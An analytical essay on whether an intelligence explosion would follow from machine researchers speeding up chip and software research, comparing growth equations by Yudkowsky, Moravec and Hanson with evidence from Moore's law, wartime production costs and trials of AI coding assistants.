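Yudkowsky's version first appeared in the essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which he announced to a mailing list in *Sites* (Yudkowsky 1996). In this version, the number of researchers doesn't matter, because the same researchers run faster. In an early text of the essay, preserved in Hanson (1998), *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, successive doublings of computer speed take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years.

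The four years don't depend on when the series starts. The start date comes from a separate guess about how much computing a human brain does. In the text Hanson quoted, computers matched people around 2035, while Chalmers cites the essay for a singularity by 2021. Chalmers also notes that Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and no longer endorses either the date or the argument from hardware trends.

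In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the scenario to explain what kind of feedback changes the shape of a growth curve, starting with an analogy to saving. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond that pays $500 a year. Income rises to $100,500 a year, but total earnings still grow linearly. If the saver reinvests the interest every year, total earnings grow exponentially. The curve changes shape only if gains keep feeding back in proportion to what has already accumulated, so a single gain isn't enough.

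For chip research, Yudkowsky imagined that the researchers are uploads, meaning human minds that run as software, and that they always run on the latest chips. Let *s* be the speed of computers relative to the start, *t* calendar time and *y* the subjective time that the researchers have spent. For human researchers *y* and *t* are the same, and the old trend is *s* = e^*t*. If research time is what drives progress, the trend is really *s* = e^*y*. Researchers running at speed *s* live through *s* subjective years per calendar year, so

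d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*.

Rearranging gives e^(−*y*) d*y* = d*t*. Integrating both sides gives −e^(−*y*) = *t* − *C*, where *C* is a constant that depends on the starting point. Therefore

*y* = −ln(*C* − *t*),

and the speed of computers, e^*y*, is 1/(*C* − *t*). Both become infinite at *t* = *C*.

Yudkowsky left the units out of this equation. One unit of time is how long the old trend takes to multiply speed by e, about 2.72. With a doubling time of 18 months, one unit is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. If researchers start at human speed, *C* is one unit, so computers would reach infinite speed after 26 months.

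The 1996 method gives a later date for the same trend because it assumes that researchers work at the old speed until each doubling is complete. The doublings take 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on, which add up to 36 months. In the equation, even the smallest improvement speeds researchers up at once.

| Speed (start = 1) | Months elapsed, human researchers | Machine researchers, upgraded at each doubling | Machine researchers, upgraded continuously |
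| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 36 | 27 | 19.5 |
| 8 | 54 | 31.5 | 22.7 |
| 64 | 108 | 35.4 | 25.6 |
| 1,024 | 180 | 35.96 | 25.94 |

Real chips arrive in generations, so the stepwise column is probably more realistic. Longer waits between upgrades push the date back further. If researchers could move to new chips only after every second doubling, the steps would take 36 months, then 9, then 2.25, and so on, for a total of 48 months.

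The bottom rows also show that the date hardly depends on where growth stops. If some limit held computers to 64 times their starting speed, researchers would reach it less than three weeks before the date when the equation predicts infinite speed. So the equation could roughly predict when the process ends, even though it can't predict how fast computers will become.

### A decade without progress

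The method does not require an exponential trend. Yudkowsky's general rule is d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*), where *f*(*y*) is the speed that computers would have reached after *y* years of research at human speed. A forecaster can draw any curve, including one with pauses, for a world in which humans keep doing the research. To convert it to calendar time, the forecaster divides the subjective length of each stretch of research by the researchers' speed.

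Yudkowsky considered a case in which human engineers would have made no hardware progress from 2020 to 2030, when a hard-won breakthrough brought the next doubling. Researchers who already ran 64 times faster than people would need the same ten years of work, but they would finish it in 57 calendar days.

The conversion helps much less early on. At twice human speed the same stagnation lasts five calendar years, and at human speed it lasts all ten. Transistors may already be in such a period, since on Shah's figures their cost stopped falling in 2012. Machine researchers who began at human speed during a plateau would have no better chips to move to until they had worked through it. Their initial advantage would have to come from something else, such as greater numbers or better software.

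The figure of 64 comes from a test of how strong the feedback is. If the uploads had chips from six doublings in the future, but not the knowledge of how to make them, their rate of progress per calendar year would immediately rise 64-fold. Yudkowsky expected a far smaller effect from giving human engineers faster computers.

### Moravec's mixed workforce

In Yudkowsky's model all the researchers are machines from the start. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, kept the human researchers and let machines join them gradually, as Solomonoff had, but made the machines' contribution depend on the speed of computers instead of a yearly budget. (Vernor Vinge is the science fiction writer who introduced the term "singularity" for such a change.)

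Moravec assumed that computer speed, *V*, grows exponentially with the world's knowledge, *W* (*V* = e^*W*), so each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. One discovery might halve the operations a task needs, another might get twice the computing from the same number of gates (a chip's basic logic circuits), and a third might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together they would make computers eight times as capable.

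If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, d*W*/d*t* = 1 and speed follows the usual exponential. If computers do all the work, d*W*/d*t* = *V*, which is Yudkowsky's equation in different letters. The case that Moravec considered most realistic has people working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more:

d*W*/d*t* = 1 + *V*, which gives *V* = 1/(e^(−*t*) − 1).

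The curve reaches infinity at *t* = 0, so earlier years have negative values of *t*. Long before then, the curve is almost exactly the old exponential, e^*t*. The curve is always 1 + *V* times that exponential, where *V* is also the machines' contribution to research as a multiple of the human one. Hardware is therefore 10% above the old trend line when machines do a tenth as much research as people, and at twice the trend line, or one doubling ahead of schedule, when they do as much as people.

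With an 18-month doubling time, machines reach a tenth of the human contribution 62 months before their own contribution becomes infinite. They match the human contribution 18 months before that point.

On this model, a chart of hardware progress would give very little warning. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the typical yearly shock to the cost of a transistor is 0.24 in log terms, or about 27%, so a 10% departure from the trend would be undetectable. Even the factor-of-two departure at parity is within one standard deviation of an ordinary ten-year forecast. The share of research that machines do would be a much earlier sign.

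Moravec thought *V* = e^*W*, where *V* is computing speed and *W* is knowledge, was "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a larger stock of knowledge takes more computing. He expected weaker assumptions to remove the infinity sooner than they did. Speed still became infinite in a finite time when it grew as the exponential of the square root of knowledge, and even when it grew only as the square of knowledge. The curve returned to an exponential only when speed was proportional to knowledge.

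Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced this with a cleaner result. Let the rate of growth of *x* be *x* raised to the power 1 + 1/*n*, starting from *x* = 1. Then

*x* = (*n*/(*n* − *t*))^*n*,

which becomes infinite at *t* = *n*. Any power above 1 leads to infinity, but as the power gets closer to 1 the date moves further and further away.

This makes it possible to weaken the feedback in Yudkowsky's model. If chips again double in speed every 18 months under human researchers, one unit of time is 26 months. With *n* = 1, doubling the researchers' speed doubles the pace of progress, and chip speed becomes infinite after 26 months. With *n* = 2, doubling their speed raises the pace by only 41%, and chip speed becomes infinite after 52 months. With *n* = 10, it raises the pace by 7%, and infinity is almost 22 years away. Each doubling then takes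 about 7% less time than the one before, and the first ten take 130 months instead of 180. A forecaster who extended the old exponential would be wrong by about four years after a decade, a smaller error than many in the ordinary history of computing. The strength of the feedback therefore matters much more to a forecaster than whether the formula contains an infinity.

Moravec also found curves between the exponential and the hyperbolic. If *x* grows at the rate *x*(1 + ln *x*), each doubling takes less time than the last, but *x* never reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord expects this kind of growth from AI improving AI. Squaring the logarithm in that formula makes *x* reach infinity in a finite time.

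Some people reject models that reach infinity in finite time. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil doubted that anyone could justify a power greater than 1, and tentatively ruled out such growth because infinite information is so unlikely. Sandberg also describes economists who rule it out formally, by requiring that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never start from zero at a finite date in the past. They conclude that only exponential growth is left.

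Sandberg replies that a growth model doesn't need to hold forever. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, which mark where the theory fails but don't stop it from working elsewhere. He would judge a growth model mainly by how well it fits the past and present. That seems right, but it gives no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's equation to a plain exponential in calendar time, because both fit the era of human researchers equally well.

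### What the equations assume

Yudkowsky assumed that everything speeds up together. He put the entire economy on the new chips, including the researchers, the engineers, the customers who buy chips and the investors who pay for factories, with robots supplying fast hands and senses. If part of the process stays at its old pace, the result can change completely. Suppose half of each 18-month doubling goes into thinking and the other half into laboratory and factory work that never gets faster. With upgrades at each doubling, successive doublings take 18, 13.5, 11.25 and about 10.1 months, and none takes less than nine. Growth settles into a new exponential, twice as fast as the old one, and does not reach infinity in a finite time.

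The *n* = 2 case above also has feedback at less than full strength, but it still reaches infinity because extra thinking can always make up for some of the slow physical work, perhaps by reducing the number of experiments through better planning. That isn't possible when the physical work takes a fixed nine months. Yudkowsky allowed for a physical bottleneck by proposing to replace the curve for computer speed with one for the speed of sensors and manipulators, so that the pace would depend on how quickly that equipment improves.

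*The historical curve is exponential in research time.* Hanson objected in 1998 that doubling times over the previous half century had not changed in proportion to the number of people working on computer hardware, and he did not expect doubling their number the next year to double the pace. He had no figures and asked whether anyone did. The objection applies most directly to Solomonoff's second equation, in which doubling the number of researchers makes the trend twice as steep. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's version, in which the researchers get faster but their number stays the same. But if progress stayed exponential only because research effort kept growing, a fixed group of researchers would not see steady doublings even in subjective time.

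In the same exchange, Damien Sullivan disputed Yudkowsky's claim that past progress came from "constant, unenhanced minds", pointing out that engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. This feedback had produced exponential growth for years, so Sullivan saw no reason why more of it should be explosive. If he is right about how much the tools contributed, the historical curve already includes some of the feedback, and adding the full effect to that curve would count part of it twice.

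*No physical limit stops the process early.* Yudkowsky accepted that infinite computation in a finite time would require physics very different from what we know. Chalmers adds that human thinking is probably nowhere near the physical limits on speed, so the process could go a long way before reaching them. People have also announced limits too early. In November 1996 Eugene Leitl told Yudkowsky that computing was already "in the saturation zone", but price-performance in Nordhaus's series grew by more than 80% a year over the next decade.

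### Hanson's objection

Yudkowsky called his 2008 scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". As computing got cheaper, people would create more uploads as well as faster ones, and sooner or later someone would try to make them more intelligent. He also couldn't explain how a civilisation would move onto its own computers so neatly.

Yudkowsky had earlier defended the 1996 series as a "least-case argument". In his 1998 reply to Hanson, he argued that the series was pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence beyond speed. Hanson replied that it might be greatly optimistic in other ways, which Yudkowsky would have to address before using it as a lower limit on growth. Hanson has the stronger argument, because a scenario that leaves out factors that would speed up growth is conservative only if it doesn't also leave out factors that would slow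 it down.

In the comments on the 2008 post, Hanson called the model "extremely stark" because it lacks the usual ingredients of even the simplest growth models in economics. He also pointed out that a loop in which each factor encourages the next doesn't have to accelerate. He had spelled out the alternative in a message about Moravec's equations, Hanson (1999), *Re: Hans Moravec*. Economists usually assume that output depends on several factors, such as equipment, technology, population and skills, each raised to a power below 1:

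d*Y*/d*t* = *F*₁^*a*₁ × *F*₂^*a*₂ × …

Increasing any one factor alone brings diminishing returns, but increasing all the factors together brings increasing returns if their exponents add up to more than 1.

Suppose research has a power of 0.5 and factories and laboratory equipment have 0.3 each. Doubling research alone raises the right-hand side by 41%, while doubling all three multiplies it by 2.14. If only research grows in step with output, output increases at a rate proportional to its level raised to the power 0.5, which is slower than exponential growth. If all three grow in step with output, the power is 1.1. This is Moravec's equation with *n* = 10, which reaches infinity, though not soon. Hanson's question about machine researchers is therefore whether adding them is enough to push the sum of the powers past 1.

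Adding the missing factors doesn't necessarily remove the infinity. Sandberg reviews a model in which the human population is fixed and research depends on labour, equipment and existing technology. The model can still reach infinity if the exponents on equipment and existing technology add up to more than 1, even when neither could produce explosive growth alone.

Hanson advised starting from the equations that have best explained economic growth so far, which is good advice for the factors that machines leave unchanged. But in every economy on record, skilled workers had to grow up and go to school and could not be copied, a restriction that Solomonoff's first equation removes.

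## What smarter minds and human augmentation would add

In the equations of Solomonoff, Yudkowsky and Moravec, researchers become more numerous or faster, but not smarter. Extra computing power could also go into building larger minds or finding better designs for them. People might improve too, through genes, implants or software, and human engineers could then change the hardware trend without handing the work to machines. The size of the effect depends on whether each gain helps produce the next, and how long that takes.

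### Number, speed, size and design

Suppose a laboratory that runs one machine researcher gets four times as much computing power. It could run four copies, run the same mind four times as fast, run a mind with four times as many working parts, or use the extra power for experiments that might yield a better design. In 2013 Yudkowsky informally ranked better design first, then size and speed in no particular order, and more copies last.

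The argument for favoring faster minds over more minds comes from computer science. One fast processor can do the work of ten slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but ten slow processors can't always do the work of one fast one. This is also why extra cores did not fully make up for stalled clock speeds. Discoveries often have to come in sequence too, since nobody could invent the transistor before learning about electricity. Yudkowsky also points out that Intel could have doubled its research staff, with some strain, but did not try this as a way to bring out new chips twice as fast. This is weak evidence because, as the researcher Carl Shulman suggested in comments on a draft, Intel may have had good reason to wait for other people's discoveries.

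Yudkowsky's main example of how little adding more people can help is a chess game from 1999. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. The extra people did help, since the team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but not enough to beat him. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions during the game, and conceded that this substantially weakened the evidence.

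The example may be a poor guide to machines, because most of the team were weak players who could share ideas only by writing to each other. Copies of one AI would all start with the same skills and might pass each other parts of their internal state. Yudkowsky uses this point to argue that machines could outdo human science, but it also undermines his case for ranking the number of minds low, since a thousand copies might work together much better than a thousand people do.

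The evidence on size comes mostly from brains. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better design. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so humans would have evolved much sooner if size had been enough. Among living people, brain size and IQ correlate at about 0.3, so size would account for about 9% of the variation in IQ. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average would score four or five points higher. This may exaggerate the effect of size, because a well-fed childhood could raise both brain size and IQ. No living person has a brain three times the normal size, so the data can't show how such a brain would perform.

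Yudkowsky has a better argument from evolution. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra brain tissue had brought little benefit, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient, doing the same work with less energy. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so larger brains must have been worth the extra energy. The argument does not show how much more capable the larger brains were.

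Yudkowsky's case for design rests on the observation that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual work. But humans also have language, which lets knowledge build up across millions of people and many generations. If most of the human advantage came from crossing the threshold to language, a better brain design might never bring a comparable gain again. Yudkowsky replies that people still exchange knowledge slowly and imperfectly, so they have probably only just crossed it. His reply is a guess about how much improvement remains, and the top of the ranking still has little measured support.

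Yudkowsky, like Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, expects software to improve before chips do. He assumes that an AI would invest where returns come soonest, and compares an investment that grows 100-fold in a year with one that grows 0.1% in an hour. Compounded hourly, the second would grow about 6,300-fold in a year. An AI would therefore rewrite its own software and rent existing computers before it waited for better ones.

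### Whether each generation improves the next

If Chalmers's proportionality thesis is right, gains in intelligence carry over in full from designers to the systems they design. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a thousandfold after 73 generations. Chalmers considers the thesis perhaps the most promising place to attack the argument for an explosion. For example, if the gains instead halved each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level, even though each generation improved on the one before.

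Chalmers also combines the thesis with the feedback from faster chips. If every two subjective years of work produce a machine that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, infinitely many generations fit into four calendar years, as in Yudkowsky's series. Most of the early change is in speed, though. After ten generations, the machines are about a thousand times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent.

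Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and suggests that a fairly small difference in ability made a very large difference to what each could design. But Turing drew on other people's work, and the computers he helped design were far less intelligent than he was. The comparison shows that talented people can design much better machines, but it doesn't show that minds can keep designing better minds.

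The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's case against the singularity gives a counterargument. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. This is a good reply to anyone who equates the two, but it doesn't test the proportionality thesis directly, because the designers were human throughout those fifty years and the thesis is about what happens when designers become more intelligent.

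Yudkowsky uses human evolution as evidence instead. *Homo erectus* took about 1.8 million years to become *Homo sapiens*, less than the 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*. Improvements to the brain therefore don't seem to have taken longer and longer to evolve. Yudkowsky accepts that named fossils are arbitrary markers, and that selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time. Natural selection also produced these improvements without any brain designing its successor. At most, the record suggests that minds did not become steeply harder to improve on the way to the human level.

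### Computer chess and the choice of scale

In a 2018 post for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, the computer scientist Ed Felten used computer chess to argue that returns might diminish. Chess players measure skill by Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64% against them, counting a draw as half a win. From the 1980s on, the ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line, although computing power and algorithmic efficiency both grew exponentially.

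Exponential growth in a machine's intelligence might bring only linear growth in its ability to design machines. In Felten's equation, intelligence *I* grows at a rate proportional to log *I*. By time *T* it reaches roughly *T* log *T*, which rises barely faster than a straight line. Felten found it very plausible that machine design works this way, though he did not claim to know, and put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

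One reply is that the straight line comes partly from the rating scale. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, and an 800-point lead to odds of a hundred to one, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Moore's law has the same ambiguity. As Intel's research effort rose exponentially, the number of transistors on a chip also grew exponentially, but the number of doublings grew linearly.

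For the feedback loop, what matters is how much a more skilful designer achieves in a year. Let *x* be computing power, starting at 1, and keep Felten's assumption that skill grows only with its logarithm, so that skill is 1 + ln *x*. There are at least two ways to complete the loop:

- Skill determines the *amount* of computing power that designers add each year. Then *x* grows at the rate 1 + ln *x*, which is close to Felten's equation.
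- Skill determines the *percentage* by which they improve it. Then *x* grows at the rate *x*(1 + ln *x*), which is Moravec's curve between the exponential and the hyperbolic.

Suppose both versions start at the pace of an 18-month doubling time. Ten doublings would then take 15 years with designers who never improved, about 330 years under the first version, and about four and a half years under the second. The chess data fit both versions equally well. Human chip engineers have achieved fairly steady percentage gains over long periods, which favours the second, but it took a growing number of engineers to sustain them.

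Chess also provides some evidence that design matters. By Yudkowsky's figures, IBM's Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion FLOP/s, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with a fifth of the computing speed. A rating gap of that size gives the stronger program an expected score of about 95%. The comparison overstates the newer program's gain in efficiency, because Deep Blue also had hundreds of special-purpose chess chips whose work isn't included in a FLOP/s figure.

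### Augmented people

Even if every generation of minds improves the next by the same proportion, the pace of improvement depends on how long a generation takes. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last. Because a small share of the neutrons emerged late, the reaction took two minutes to double. If the neutrons released immediately had sustained the same ratio on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

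The 73 generations in the earlier example would take 18 years at three months each, but 1,800 years at 25 years each, which is about how long it takes to raise and train a scientist. The length of a human generation is the main handicap of any programme that improves people by biological means.

Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" (IA) for raising human ability with technology. In a 1993 essay he listed IA among the routes to superhuman intelligence and argued that it might be easier than building AI from nothing, because it starts with minds that already work. In 1998 he agreed that IA might be slow to develop but thought it could become explosive once it arrived. He also rated it less likely than a future in which no singularity happens because people never learn to manage complex software.

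Genetic enhancement could in principle lead to further enhancement, since some of the enhanced children might become better geneticists. But each cycle takes about 25 years. If hardware price-performance doubled every two years in the meantime, it would grow nearly 6,000-fold before the first enhanced generation finished its training. Breeding several generations from cells in a laboratory, if that became possible, would speed up selection, but the resulting children would still take as long to grow up.

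**Brain-computer interfaces**, which read signals from the brain or send signals into it, could have a shorter cycle. Engineers can update the software in days, but new implants need surgery and trials that take years. The gains would compound only if an interface improved the thinking that goes into designing interfaces. Letting researchers share complex ideas directly might do that, but faster typing probably would not. Yudkowsky expects machines to be much easier to improve, because brains are hard to read and even harder to edit.

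**Computer tools** have the shortest cycle, since a programmer can build a better tool in the morning and use it in the afternoon, but many of their gains don't compound. Yudkowsky gives the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. A compiler that optimises its own code might run 50% faster, but optimising itself a second time would add nothing, because the faster compiler is no better at optimising.

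### Engelbart's programme

The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closer than almost anyone to a deliberate programme of self-improving tools. Nielsen (2015) quotes his 1962 goal of "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation". Engelbart's team would build computer tools, use them to build better ones, and repeat. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated tools including the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

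Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) draw opposite lessons from this in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson argues that Engelbart had nearly ideal conditions, with a very general technology, a skilled team and a long head start, yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. He thinks this is because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In his view, even seeing modern software would not have helped Engelbart much. If he is right, a small group of AIs that improved itself in isolation should run into the same problem.

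Yudkowsky argues that Engelbart's tools didn't improve the part of the work that mattered. Most of the effort in writing goes into finding good ideas and arguments, which happens in parts of the brain that a mouse can't change. If Engelbart overestimated the share of effort spent fighting the typewriter by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20% would have been only 2%, leaving very little to reinvest. An AI that could rewrite its own methods of thinking would not have this limitation. Hanson found the low estimate hard to believe and asked why better tools for making tools shouldn't also count as recursive.

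Engelbart's failure is not evidence for either explanation over the other, because both predict it. His ideas also never got a complete trial. *Doug Engelbart's Unfinished Revolution* (Karabeg, 2014) reports that Engelbart felt at the end of his life that the world had understood and implemented only 3.6% of them. His tools did spread, though, and chip designers came to use them too. The hardware trend already includes the help of these tools, as it does with the design tools that Sullivan pointed to, so a forecaster who extends the trend assumes that tools will keep improving at about the usual rate.

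### How much AI assistants speed up research

AI assistants are the best current candidate for augmentation that compounds, because they can do some of the thinking that Engelbart's tools left to people, and developers release new models every few months. Chip designers use AI too, but most of the evidence concerns software.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop with forecasters, policy experts and researchers from leading AI companies. The companies were already using their newest models to develop the next ones, mainly by having them write code. Anthropic reported that AI made its security engineers three times as fast at resolving certain problems that usually took 10 to 15 minutes of reading code. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Another participant had used AI to create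 about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. These are selected successes, and the report concludes that the exact gains from AI coding tools were not yet clear.

Randomised trials provide better evidence, and the best known of them found a slowdown. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied 16 experienced programmers as they completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer, yet the programmers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by about 20%. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, and by late 2026 AI agents often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to current tools. The programmers' mistake is still a good reason to distrust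 people's estimates of their own speed-up.

A large speed-up on one task may also make little difference to a whole project. Suppose programming takes a quarter of the time on a research project and AI makes programming three times as fast. The project then takes about 83% of its original time, so research goes 1.2 times as fast. Even instant programming would make research only 1.33 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and some of the workshop's participants expected it to keep AI progress at a manageable pace.

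Others expected AI to take over a growing share of the work, so that a 20% gain would become tenfold and later a hundredfold. Toner and colleagues add that automation might spread while its results became too small to sustain further gains, or that progress might keep creating new kinds of work that only people could do. They warn that early data may not show which of these is happening, since every side can explain a temporary surge or stall.

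Hardware data would be even less help. If AI made chip researchers 20% more productive and chips improved 20% faster as a result, a two-year doubling time would shrink to 20 months. With yearly shocks as large as those in Farmer and Lafond's transistor data, it would take nearly fifty years to tell the two rates apart with 95% confidence.

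## Whether chip research gets harder fast enough to cancel the acceleration

Keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so chip research has clearly become harder. But the same figures imply that the difficulty grew far too slowly to cancel the acceleration, as long as machine research effort grows as fast as chip performance. This conclusion assumes that research effort drove the trend and that further research is still as effective as it was before 2014, and both assumptions are open to doubt.

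### Three explanations for one curve

For decades, chip performance, the total number of chips ever made and the effort spent on chip research all grew roughly exponentially. Because they rose together, researchers cannot tell from these trends alone whether performance depended on production, on research or on neither, which statisticians call an identification problem.

Wright's law is the observation that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed it for aircraft in 1936. In symbols,

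cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

where *x* is cumulative production and *B* and *w* are constants. If *w* is 0.32, each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%. The usual explanation is that people get better at making things by making them.

A technology can appear to obey Wright's law even if production has no effect on its cost. Suppose cost falls at a steady rate *m* and cumulative production *x* grows at a steady rate *g*. Each year ln(cost) falls by *m* and ln *x* rises by *g*, so ln(cost) falls by *m*/*g* for each unit increase in ln *x*, which is Wright's law with *w* = *m*/*g*.

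Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law with Moore's law on 62 technologies. They took Moore's law to mean that the cost of any technology falls exponentially with time. They fitted each law to the data before a given date and compared its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The test probably overstated the advantage of Wright's law, because those forecasts used actual production figures for the forecast years, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

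The laws performed so similarly because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Nagy and colleagues also tried a model that used both time and production. It fit past data well but forecast badly, which suggests it could not separate the effects of the two.

The explanations lead to different forecasts once production or research departs from its past trend. The table shows this for a hypothetical technology whose cost halves every two years while its cumulative production doubles every year.

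| What changes | Next halving if cost follows the calendar | If cost follows production | If cost follows research effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factories expand, so cumulative production doubles every six months | 2 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| Research effort rises tenfold, and production grows as before | 2 years | 2 years | About 2.5 months |

An intelligence explosion that began with software would look like the second row, because machines could multiply research effort years before anyone could build many more fabs. A forecaster using Wright's law would expect chip costs to stay on trend during that period, and past data can't rule this out. This is a case of the Lucas critique, the argument that a statistical regularity may fail once the conditions that produced it change.

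### When production left its trend

To separate the explanations, researchers need a case in which production left its trend for reasons that had little to do with cost. In ordinary markets, lower costs can raise production as well as result from it, because cheaper goods sell more. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studies American military production during the Second World War, when the armed forces mostly ordered what the fighting required, whatever it cost. US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and output of many products later levelled off or fell.

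Ford, for example, started making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September, but had cut output sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per car still kept falling, which suggests that cost depended on the total number of cars built rather than the monthly rate. But labour per car would also have kept falling if production simply became more efficient with time, so data from one product isn't enough to tell whether total output or time was responsible.

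Lafond and colleagues therefore pooled hundreds of products. They split the average fall in log cost into a steady trend over time and a part proportional to the growth of cumulative production.

| Data | Average monthly fall in cost | Share due to the time trend | Fall in cost per doubling of experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 33% | 14% |
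| Unit costs of 523 military products | 0.8% | 60% | 4% |
| Contract prices for branches of the War Department | 0.8% | 54% | 7% |

In the first row, experience grew by about 20% a month, and each 1% of growth cut labour by about 0.22%. Growth in experience therefore accounts for 4.4 points of the 6.6% monthly fall in labour, and the time trend accounts for the other 2.2 points.

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time mattered about equally. The division depends partly on guesses about how much factories had produced before the war, but they judge that the time trend's share could not plausibly exceed about 70%. The contract prices are the weakest evidence, because the effect of experience on them disappeared when they let each branch have its own time trend.

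If chips behaved like the average wartime product, about half of the decline in their cost would depend on how fast production grew. Doubling the growth rate of production would then make cost fall 1.5 times as fast, so if cost had been halving every two years, it would halve every 16 months. The comparison is loose, though, because wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, while each generation of chips needs new designs and a new manufacturing process.

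The war data are good evidence against the idea that costs depend only on time, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of research. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research spending, which grew very fast during the war, so some of the improvement they attribute to experience or time may have come from research.

### The research effort behind Moore's law

Moore's law was also partly a target. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) note in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that people often viewed the doubling of transistor density as a goal for research programmes. If chipmakers hired more engineers whenever they risked falling behind schedule, the steady trend would mainly show that the industry kept spending enough to stay on it, and the amount spent would be a better measure of how hard the work had become.

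It is also unclear whether chipmakers would use cheap machine researchers to save money while keeping the same schedule, or to go faster. Buyers now spend so much on AI chips that a company that could release better ones sooner would have a strong reason to do so.

Bloom and colleagues estimated the bill using a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

If research productivity is constant, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. To test this for Moore's law, Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, which doubles them every two years with continuous compounding. They measured research effort by adding up the relevant research and development spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and dividing it by the wage of highly skilled workers. Effort rose 18-fold, or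 about 6.8% a year, while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

These figures support Hanson's 1998 objection to Yudkowsky. If the pace of progress had been proportional to research effort, transistor counts would have been growing 18 times as fast by 2014.

Whether chip research became "harder" depends on whether one counts doublings or transistors added. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls constant exponential growth an odd baseline. By its count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so one more doubling adds vastly more transistors than the first did, and it is unsurprising that it takes many more researchers. Between 1971 and 2014, a doubling every two years would have multiplied transistor counts by about 3 million. At that rate, with 18 times the research effort, each unit of research in 2014 added about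 160,000 times as many transistors to a chip as in 1971.

Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth was getting harder to achieve. Whether machine research would accelerate depends on how fast performance grew compared with effort, not on the choice of baseline.

### When the loop accelerates

Let *A* be the performance of chips and *S* the research effort. A standard equation that allows for rising difficulty is

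growth rate of *A* = *k* × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort brings twice the pace, and at lower values some of the extra effort goes to waste, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly progress gets harder. With effort fixed, each doubling of performance multiplies the pace by 2^(−β).

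While humans did the research, the pace stayed constant, so rising effort must have exactly offset rising difficulty. The effort term grew at λ × 6.8% a year and the difficulty term at β × 35%. Setting these equal gives

λ/β = 35/6.8 ≈ 5.

This ratio is *r*, the returns to research. It is the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. (When effort grows at a steady rate, its cumulative total eventually grows at the same rate.) If λ is 1, β is about 0.2.

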